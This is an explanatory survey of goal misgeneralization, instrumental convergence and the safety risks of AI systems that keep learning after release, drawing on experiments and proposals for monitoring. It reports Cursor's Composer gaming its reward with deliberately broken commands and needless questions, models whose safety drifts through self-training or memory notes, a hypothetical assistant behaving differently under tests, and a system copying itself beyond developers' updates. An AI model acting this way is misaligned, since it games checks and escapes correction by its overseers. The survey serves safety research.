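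The encoding of the agent's input also affected which goal it learned. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately repeated the dish's position in six layers of the input and gave the cheese's position only one. When each had a single layer, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Adding layers for the dish made domain randomization much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

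### More coverage or more change?

The regret-based methods changed the training distribution as the agent learned, but they also gave the agent more distinguishing levels. Most of the evidence suggests that the additional distinguishing levels were the important effect, and that changing the distribution was a way of providing them.

A designer who knew which levels mattered could get nearly the same protection from a fixed mixture with plenty of them as from a changing distribution. If an agent's average regret over a fixed mixture is at most ε, its average regret over any group of levels that makes up a share s of the mixture is at most ε/s. With ε = 0.02 and s = 1%, this limit is 2, which is no constraint because regret can't exceed 1. With s = 50%, the limit is 0.04.

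The experiments fit this account. Under fixed sampling, agents learned the right goal once distinguishing levels were common enough. With exact regret, the programs selected distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, and the agents usually learned the right goal. When the regret estimate failed in Keys and Chests, ACCEL still changed the distribution but did not add distinguishing levels, and its agents learned the wrong goal. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. A variant with edits that could freely move the cheese worked even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels.

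Changing the training distribution did not help when it failed to cover useful levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried programs that selected levels where the agent earned little reward. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable in most runs, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary levels. Agents trained this way performed badly even in ordinary levels.

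Longer training on a fixed distribution also gives an agent more experience of rare levels. In Cheese on a Dish, when distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of the distribution, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization still achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million. This does not show that changing the distribution helps in itself, because the gap may reflect how many steps the agent spent in distinguishing levels. At a share of 0.01%, 1.5 billion steps include only about 150,000 such steps, whereas a training program that raised the share to 1% would provide 2 million within its 200 million.

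As in the earlier maze experiments, the missing control is an agent trained on a shuffled mixture of every level the program used to train its agent. Researchers would record those levels and train two new agents for the same number of updates, one on the levels in their original order and one on the shuffled mixture. If the agent trained on the shuffled levels learned the true goal as reliably as the original agent, the range of levels would explain the gain. If only the agent trained on the ordered levels did, the order would matter. If neither did, the gain would depend on choosing levels in response to each agent's own mistakes.

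The recording has to include all of training, not just the last levels. Once the mouse goes to the cheese in every level, its regret is zero everywhere, and the program could then generate only levels with the cheese in the corner. A new mouse trained on those levels might learn to run to the corner. If the original mouse started doing this, the program would detect it and bring back the other levels, which a fixed mixture can't do. Responding to the agent could therefore have some value beyond coverage, though its main practical advantage is that nobody has to guess the proxy goal in advance.

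### When the goal itself changes

Designers sometimes change the goal during training, as well as the levels. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents had one goal, such as a red cross, and 96 had one goal for 3 million steps and then another for 3 million more. The researchers then offered every agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. They fitted a score to each object for each agent. The choices were fairly consistent, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of held-out pairs.

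Agents still favoured features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. A feature shared by both goals became more attractive, and the second goal's new feature became less attractive than it would have been without the shared one. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which each feature has a weight and an object's value is roughly the sum of its features' weights. In its simplest form, training on a goal with two features changes both weights by the same amount until the goal reaches a target value v:

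new weight = old weight + (v − current value of the goal) / 2

If v is 4 and all weights start at zero, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a weight of 2 each. A red cross then has a value of 2, so training on it raises red to 3 and cross to 1, while diamond stays at 2. In this model, the agent would then be about 2.7 times as likely to choose a green diamond, with a value of 2, as a green cross, with a value of 1, although it trained on the cross more recently. If it had trained on the red cross first, it would prefer the green cross.

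A fixed mixture of the two goals would give red a weight of 2.67 and both shapes an equal weight of 1.33. Alternating between the goals many times leads to the same weights, so in this model the effect of a single switch disappears with repeated switching.

The agents' preferences depended on which goals their whole training contained, and the order of those goals seems to have had only a small effect. A version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full one, while a version that considered only the last goal did worse. Each agent came from a single training run, all used the same kind of network, and none was trained in more than two stages. Shape tended to affect these agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem, so the preferred features may differ in other settings.

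### Goals that are useful everywhere

Broad training breaks accidental links such as the one between the coin and the end of the level. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that some misleading links may survive it. Ngo and colleagues expect agents to learn the goals most consistently correlated with reward. Many real tasks require money, tools or other resources, so an agent trained on a wide range of tasks might earn reward for acquiring resources in most of them. It could then pursue resources for their own sake.

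The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for almost any final goal. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* applies this thesis to changing objectives. Frequent change favours agents with general mechanisms, and the paper predicts that these agents will remain under pressure to gather resources and preserve themselves. It also suggests that supervised fine-tuning could counteract these tendencies.

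In Brown and Young's model, a feature shared by many goals can come to dominate. If an agent trains on nine goals that are all red but differ in shape, the weights settle at 3.6 for red and 0.4 for each shape. A fixed mixture and long alternation again give the same result, so red dominates because of the breadth of the goals, not because the training distribution changes. But redness is part of each of these goals, while resources are only a means to a goal. An agent that can tell when resources will help doesn't need to value them for their own sake.

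The same problem appears on a small scale in Keys and Chests, where agents earn reward for opening chests but not for collecting keys. When a level has three keys and ten chests, every key is useful. Agents trained mostly on such levels collected more keys than they needed when keys were plentiful. Training on levels with spare keys corrected this, because collecting unneeded keys delayed opening chests and so lowered the return.

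The same remedy could work for resources in general if training included cases where acquiring more was wasteful or harmful and the reward reflected that. For instance, a simulated company might charge an agent for computing time it did not use. If hoarding never lowers the reward in training, it causes no regret, and every level is non-distinguishing with respect to hoarding. Neither a fixed mixture nor a regret-based program would then discourage it.

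*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but argues that the claim often predicts little, because in many situations none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others in the relevant sense. The claim predicts more if agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. On this view, it is less informative about an agent that books flights than about one that could take control of a government.

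### What language models have learned

Language models can reproduce the coin problem without any change to their weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown letters and then worked out a sum. Every example therefore included at least one question. Given a new expression with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the right values, but given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

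Training on biased data can have a similar result. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), models from several families were trained on questions whose correct answer was always "A". The reward was correct for every biased question, as it was for every coin at the end of a level, but the models learned to choose by position. Their behaviour also shifted on kinds of data that were not in the training set. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the shift, but unevenly.

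There is less direct evidence about resources and self-preservation. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that language models trained to maximise their score in text-based games took more power-seeking actions, and a 2022 finding that larger models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger desire to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their goals.

A later study, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. The model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and coding. Each version answered the same 76 prompts, and another language model judged whether the answers showed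 behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people.

| Stage of training | Answers judged to show such behaviour |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The fall by the end of reinforcement learning is clearer than the rise at its start. One answer changes the rate by 1.3 points, and the rate at step 200 is well above the rates just before and after it, so this peak may be partly noise. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak, but on 88% for the final model. The first increase came from preference training, before reinforcement learning began. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, from 35.5% after supervised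 fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end.

These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes such behaviour more common. They are weaker evidence about goals, because a model may stop writing about a strategy without losing the tendency to use it. None of the benchmark's six categories is specifically about acquiring resources. Maths and coding problems with checkable answers also give a model little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. Training on them therefore hardly tests an argument about agents that need resources for most of what they do.

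## What happens when deployment differs from training

Most language models stop learning when their developers release them, but the world they answer questions about keeps changing. A system that keeps learning can keep up, though it may start to behave differently from the version its developers tested. Researchers can measure how a model becomes outdated once it stops learning, but most worries about continued learning rest on small experiments and argument.

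### How frozen models go out of date

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small language models on one year of web text each and tested every model on every year. For a model trained on year s and tested on year t, they measured

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L is the loss on the test text. Subtracting the loss of a model trained on the test year itself allows for some years being harder to predict than others. The excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the years. It grew faster when the training text was older than the test text than the other way round, and a released model always faces the harder direction. Not all of this reflects changes in the world. The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which began covering many more sites in 2017.

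How quickly a model becomes outdated depends heavily on the subject. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated a 3-billion-parameter model on 114 monthly web crawls in turn, from May 2013 to July 2024, and tested the resulting versions on text from different dates. The table compares their perplexity with that of a reference model trained on all the months together. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

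| Test text | From the time of the latest update | From later dates |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 1% lower | 16% higher |
| Documentation for PyTorch, a programming library | about equal | 19% higher |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 5% higher | 15% higher |
| Wikipedia facts that had changed | 3% higher | 7% higher |
| Answers to maths questions | 3% higher | 1% higher |

Early versions of the model have more later dates to be tested on, so they count for more in the last column. They had also trained on less text, which explains part of the gap. Maths performance barely declined on later dates. The older crawls were the most useful for maths, and later updates made the model forget some of what it had learned from them.

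Updating a model can take less computation than retraining it. On general web text, a model updated each month, with half of each month's training data taken from earlier months, did about as well as a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, and used less than 40% of the computation. The older data helped with maths but raised perplexity on current PyTorch documentation by about 3%, because much of that data predates PyTorch.

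A model can also have learned both the old facts and the new ones and mix them up. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 29 versions of three programming libraries. Accuracy was the same for every version on functions that had never changed, but it fell towards the newest versions on functions that had. Even the strongest models did 5 to 10 points worse on the changed functions. How close a version was to the end of the training data did not explain the decline. Stating the version in the prompt made no measurable difference, but adding the relevant documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. When the models made mistakes, they mostly chose real functions from the right library that were wrong for the task, so their code could run without any warning.

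A model can score lower on recent questions because of how the questions are written, not because its knowledge is out of date. *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline in scores after the end of training when a language model wrote questions from scientific papers, but a clear decline with fill-in-the-blank questions about the same papers. A decline that others had reported on programming problems also disappeared when a language model rephrased the problems without changing their solutions.

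In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT replied that it had not happened. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), that version's training data ended in September 2024. But when researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in those two days, so the researchers blame the process that determines when ChatGPT searches. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, notes that Perplexity, an AI search service, also got it wrong in Wired's test, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not. Old training data made the error possible, but a model can report recent news without retraining if it searches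 for it.

### Does constant learning remove surprise?

A model that updated its weights every night would have learned of Maduro's capture by the next day, but not within hours. Continued learning shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. Shah and colleagues therefore treat everything a continual learner has experienced so far as its training data, and its next action as a test. If the situation is new, the agent can go wrong just as a frozen one can, and is corrected only afterwards.

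In the Tree Gridworld, for example, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees in a small grid. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, and extremely slowly when none are left. The agent acts and learns continuously, and nobody resets the world. The best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely felled a tree, so the grid usually held ten trees. As it got better at chopping, it earned more reward. Its experience until then fitted the goal of chopping as fast as possible just as well as the goal of chopping sustainably. As the agent became more skilled, it kept chopping even when only one to three trees remained. The researchers ran 256 copies of the world, and most lost every tree.

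The agent then received almost no reward for a long time. It eventually learned to leave the last trees alone, and the forests recovered. By the end, it chopped readily only when at least seven trees were standing. In other runs, the researchers set the regrowth rate to zero once the trees were gone. The agent still destroyed the forest, and the trees could not grow back regardless of what it learned later.

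It is debatable whether this was goal misgeneralization or a lack of ability, since the agent needed a long time to learn how to chop sustainably. Either way, it learned this only after doing the damage. Evolutionary traps pose the same problem, because natural selection never stops but can act only after animals have made the fatal choice.

The reply is that constant correction works well when no single decision matters much. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions a system makes before training catches up with it, and T the total number of decisions. Under favourable conditions, the system's total shortfall compared with a well-behaved one grows no faster than

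ρ × k × √T

If ρ is 1, k is 100, and we ignore constant factors, the limit on total harm is 100,000 over a million decisions, or 0.1 per decision. It is a million over 100 million decisions, or 0.01 per decision, so the limit on average harm shrinks as the system keeps learning. But if one decision can do a million units of harm, the limit over 100 million decisions rises to 10,000 per decision, which is too high to be useful.

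The favourable conditions include a training objective that measures harm correctly and a loss without poor local minima. A neural network's loss may have poor local minima, so we can reasonably hope that the formula holds for networks, but it has not been proven. Small decisions can also add up to serious harm if people can't understand what a system is doing, because the training objective would not measure that harm.

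The two sides mostly disagree about how quickly harm would happen and whether anyone could undo it. Supporters of correction assume that people will notice a problem and retrain the system before it does much harm. Sceptics are thinking of a single irreversible act, possibly one that prevents further correction. A system might copy itself to a computer where its developers' updates can't change it. This case is hypothetical, but the formula doesn't protect against it.

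In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a case in which correction worked. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of live users. Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training program discarded such attempts instead of penalising them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking needless questions, since it lost no reward for code it had not written. The developers noticed both habits and changed the reward. Both came from faults in the reward, not from goal misgeneralization, and they were fairly low-stakes because a programmer can usually reject a bad edit.

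### Why tests made before release expire

When a model is frozen, testers examine the same weights that people will use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain what happens when the weights change after testing. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting security flaws. Once released, it updates its weights after every conversation.

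Over six months, CodeBot might learn about attacks from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might also learn that users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, and so refuse less often. This is another way later training could erode safety training, even without an attacker. If CodeBot learned to recognise the formal style of a safety test, it might also behave more cautiously in tests than elsewhere. The original report would still accurately describe the earlier version of CodeBot, but that version would no longer be in use.

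Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current safety testing takes too many resources to repeat continuously. A model that keeps learning might also adapt to the tests, especially if their results feed into its training. Chan suggests two checks that need fewer resources. Small classifiers could monitor a model's internal activity during use, and testers could check relations that should hold whatever else changes. For example, a self-driving car should apply traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Researchers have not yet tried either check on continually learning models, and Chan doubts that the two would be enough.

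The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes keeping logs of what a model has learned and limiting how far it may drift from the tested version before testers must examine it again. The measure of drift would matter a great deal, because a limit on average change could easily miss a dangerous shift. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a model that went from refusing all of these to answering all of them would have changed only 0.01% of its answers.

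Test results for frozen models also go out of date, though more slowly. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions and tried to predict each model's score in the following year. Predictions based only on the latest year's score had an average error about a third lower than predictions based on the average of all earlier years. Scores did not always fall over time. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse at predicting citations for more recent scientific papers but better on questions about more recent news.

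### How goals might change after release

A model's goals could change along with its skills. The 2026 post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this might happen.

The simplest problem is training on signals that nobody chose with safety in mind. Before release, a company can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. Afterwards, the model learns from its work, which may reward behaviour the company doesn't want. The post compares this with how jobs change people. Someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about time, and someone who works in sales may become more manipulative.

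An agent might also revise its goals by thinking about them. If it starts out trying to be helpful, honest and harmless and finds that these goals conflict, it could rank one above the others or adopt a simpler principle that seems to cover all three. This kind of reasoning has led some people to care about animals, but it can also lead to extreme conclusions. An agent with lasting memory could keep such conclusions after a conversation ends, unlike an ordinary chatbot. According to the post, other researchers doubt whether agents will question their highest-level goals at all.

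Finally, goals might spread between copies of a model that share a memory or receive the same weight updates. One copy's conclusion would then influence all the others. An agent whose goals include lasting influence would have a reason to write memories that pass those goals on, so they might spread more readily than harmless ones.

The evidence for these three routes is uneven.

| Route | Observed | Conjecture |
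|---|---|---|
| Unchosen training signals | Composer exploited flaws in its reward, and some models that trained themselves became less safe | Long periods of work give agents new and lasting goals |
| Reflection on values | The post cites no case in a deployed agent | Agents resolve conflicts between their values and keep the result |
| Shared memory | Users pass on prompts that recreate a chatbot persona, and coding agents share files of notes | Goals spread directly from one copy to another |

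The post also lists benefits. Developers could retrain an agent soon after it misbehaved in a new situation, which might fix the problem more reliably than rewording its instructions. If an agent stored its memories as text, a monitor could inspect those memories as well as its actions. An honest agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better. Continual learners might also help automate safety research. But it is unclear whether a method that teaches an agent new skills efficiently would be equally good at correcting its values.

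### Readable memory and changing weights

How serious these risks are depends on where a system stores what it learns. A text memory adds notes to the system's input and leaves its weights unchanged, so someone can find a harmful note and delete it. When a weight update teaches the model something harmful, developers have no reliable way to remove only that. They can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but they then lose everything else the model has learned since.

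Updates also differ in whether they are bounded, meaning that something limits how far the system can move from the version its developers tested. The limit has to be measured from that version. If each night's training may move the weights by up to one unit from the day before, they could be 365 units away after a year. Text memory can also have a large effect if nobody limits what goes into it.

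Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed harmful drift with both kinds of storage. They had two 7-billion-parameter models generate coding tasks and train on them for 200 steps. The models' safety, tested every ten steps, declined gradually. In a related model, extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training.

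They also tested a coding agent whose weights never changed. The agent wrote down strategies while solving ordinary software problems, and the researchers then gave it harmful coding requests with these notes in its input. It refused 54.4% of the requests, compared with 99.4% without the notes. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. The researchers did not test unrelated notes of similar length, so part of the drop may have come from having a lot of programming text in the input.

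Text memory could also make behaviour change suddenly. In a 100-round customer service simulation, an agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds. It then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earned high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. This was only one simulation, with ten test questions at each check, but it shows that being able to read an agent's memory helps only if someone does so in time. When learning changed the weights instead, the decline was slow enough for regular tests to have caught it.

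Storing everything an agent has learned in a few text files has another drawback, because those files are much easier to copy than a large model's weights. Even so, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes opaque, unbounded weight updates as the more dangerous design. It says companies are somewhat unlikely to offer them to the public, but some might still use them internally for difficult research. One argument for doing so is that an AI system could not hold several entirely new fields of knowledge in its notes alone.

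### What current systems do

As of late 2026, the major developers' products learn from use mainly through memory. In June, OpenAI launched a new version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that builds memories from a user's past chats. Users can read and correct a summary of these memories. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that, depending on the plan and region, the memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected services such as Gmail. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that the summary does not contain everything, so users can read only part of the memory.

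Anthropic offers something similar for agents that businesses build on its Claude models. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that the memories are files, which developers can export and edit, and that agents can share what they have learned. A scheduled process, also called dreaming, reviews earlier sessions for patterns worth keeping (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports that Harvey, a company that uses the agents for legal work, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests. Businesses therefore already use shared memory of the kind that could carry goals between agents, though none of these documents reports goals spreading this way.

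Cursor does update its model's weights, and Jackson and colleagues can release a new version of Composer every five hours. Each cycle collects users' reactions to the current version, adjusts the weights and runs a set of tests before release. In a comparison on live users, the new training raised the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. The weights are frozen between releases, so Cursor still follows the usual sequence of training, testing and release, but faster. Five hours leaves time for automated tests, but not for the months of expert probing that a major new model may receive.

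### Recognising the unfamiliar and asking for help

A system could also avoid some mistakes by noticing that a situation is unfamiliar and asking someone before it acts. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on clear worktops might find a vase in its way. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase would matter, so more training on the same data would not help, but the robot could find out by asking someone.

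Agents have difficulty knowing when to ask for help. In 2024, Tu Trinh, Benjamin Plaut and colleagues tested ways of deciding this in CoinRun, where agents had learned to run to the end of a level instead of seeking the coin, and in a maze game with a similar problem. An agent could hand control to a mentor that had trained on the new levels. Sophisticated methods for detecting unusual inputs did poorly, perhaps because a level with a displaced coin looks much like any other. The simple rule of asking for help after a long time on an unsolved level did better. That rule suits a game in which wasted time does little harm, but in the tree world with no regrowth, the agent would ask for help only after the last tree was gone.

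Some theoretical results cover irreversible mistakes. In 2025, Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell described an algorithm that asks a mentor for help to avoid catastrophic errors. They proved that its performance approaches the mentor's over time, while how often it asks falls towards zero. A mentor may not always be available, so Sarah Liaw and Plaut studied agents that can fall back on a safe action, such as doing nothing. Their guarantee needs stronger assumptions, and doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when driving on a motorway.

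In 2025, Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and colleagues told language-model agents that they could quit a task, and should quit if they could not rule out harmful consequences. Safety ratings rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Without the instruction, the agents tended to carry on even when there was danger.

An agent that continues to learn may lose the habit of asking before it acts if it is rewarded for finishing tasks. Composer instead learned to ask more, because its reward made a needless question safer than a risky edit. Training an agent to ask at the right times therefore requires a reward that accounts for both the disruption of asking and the harm of going ahead without asking.
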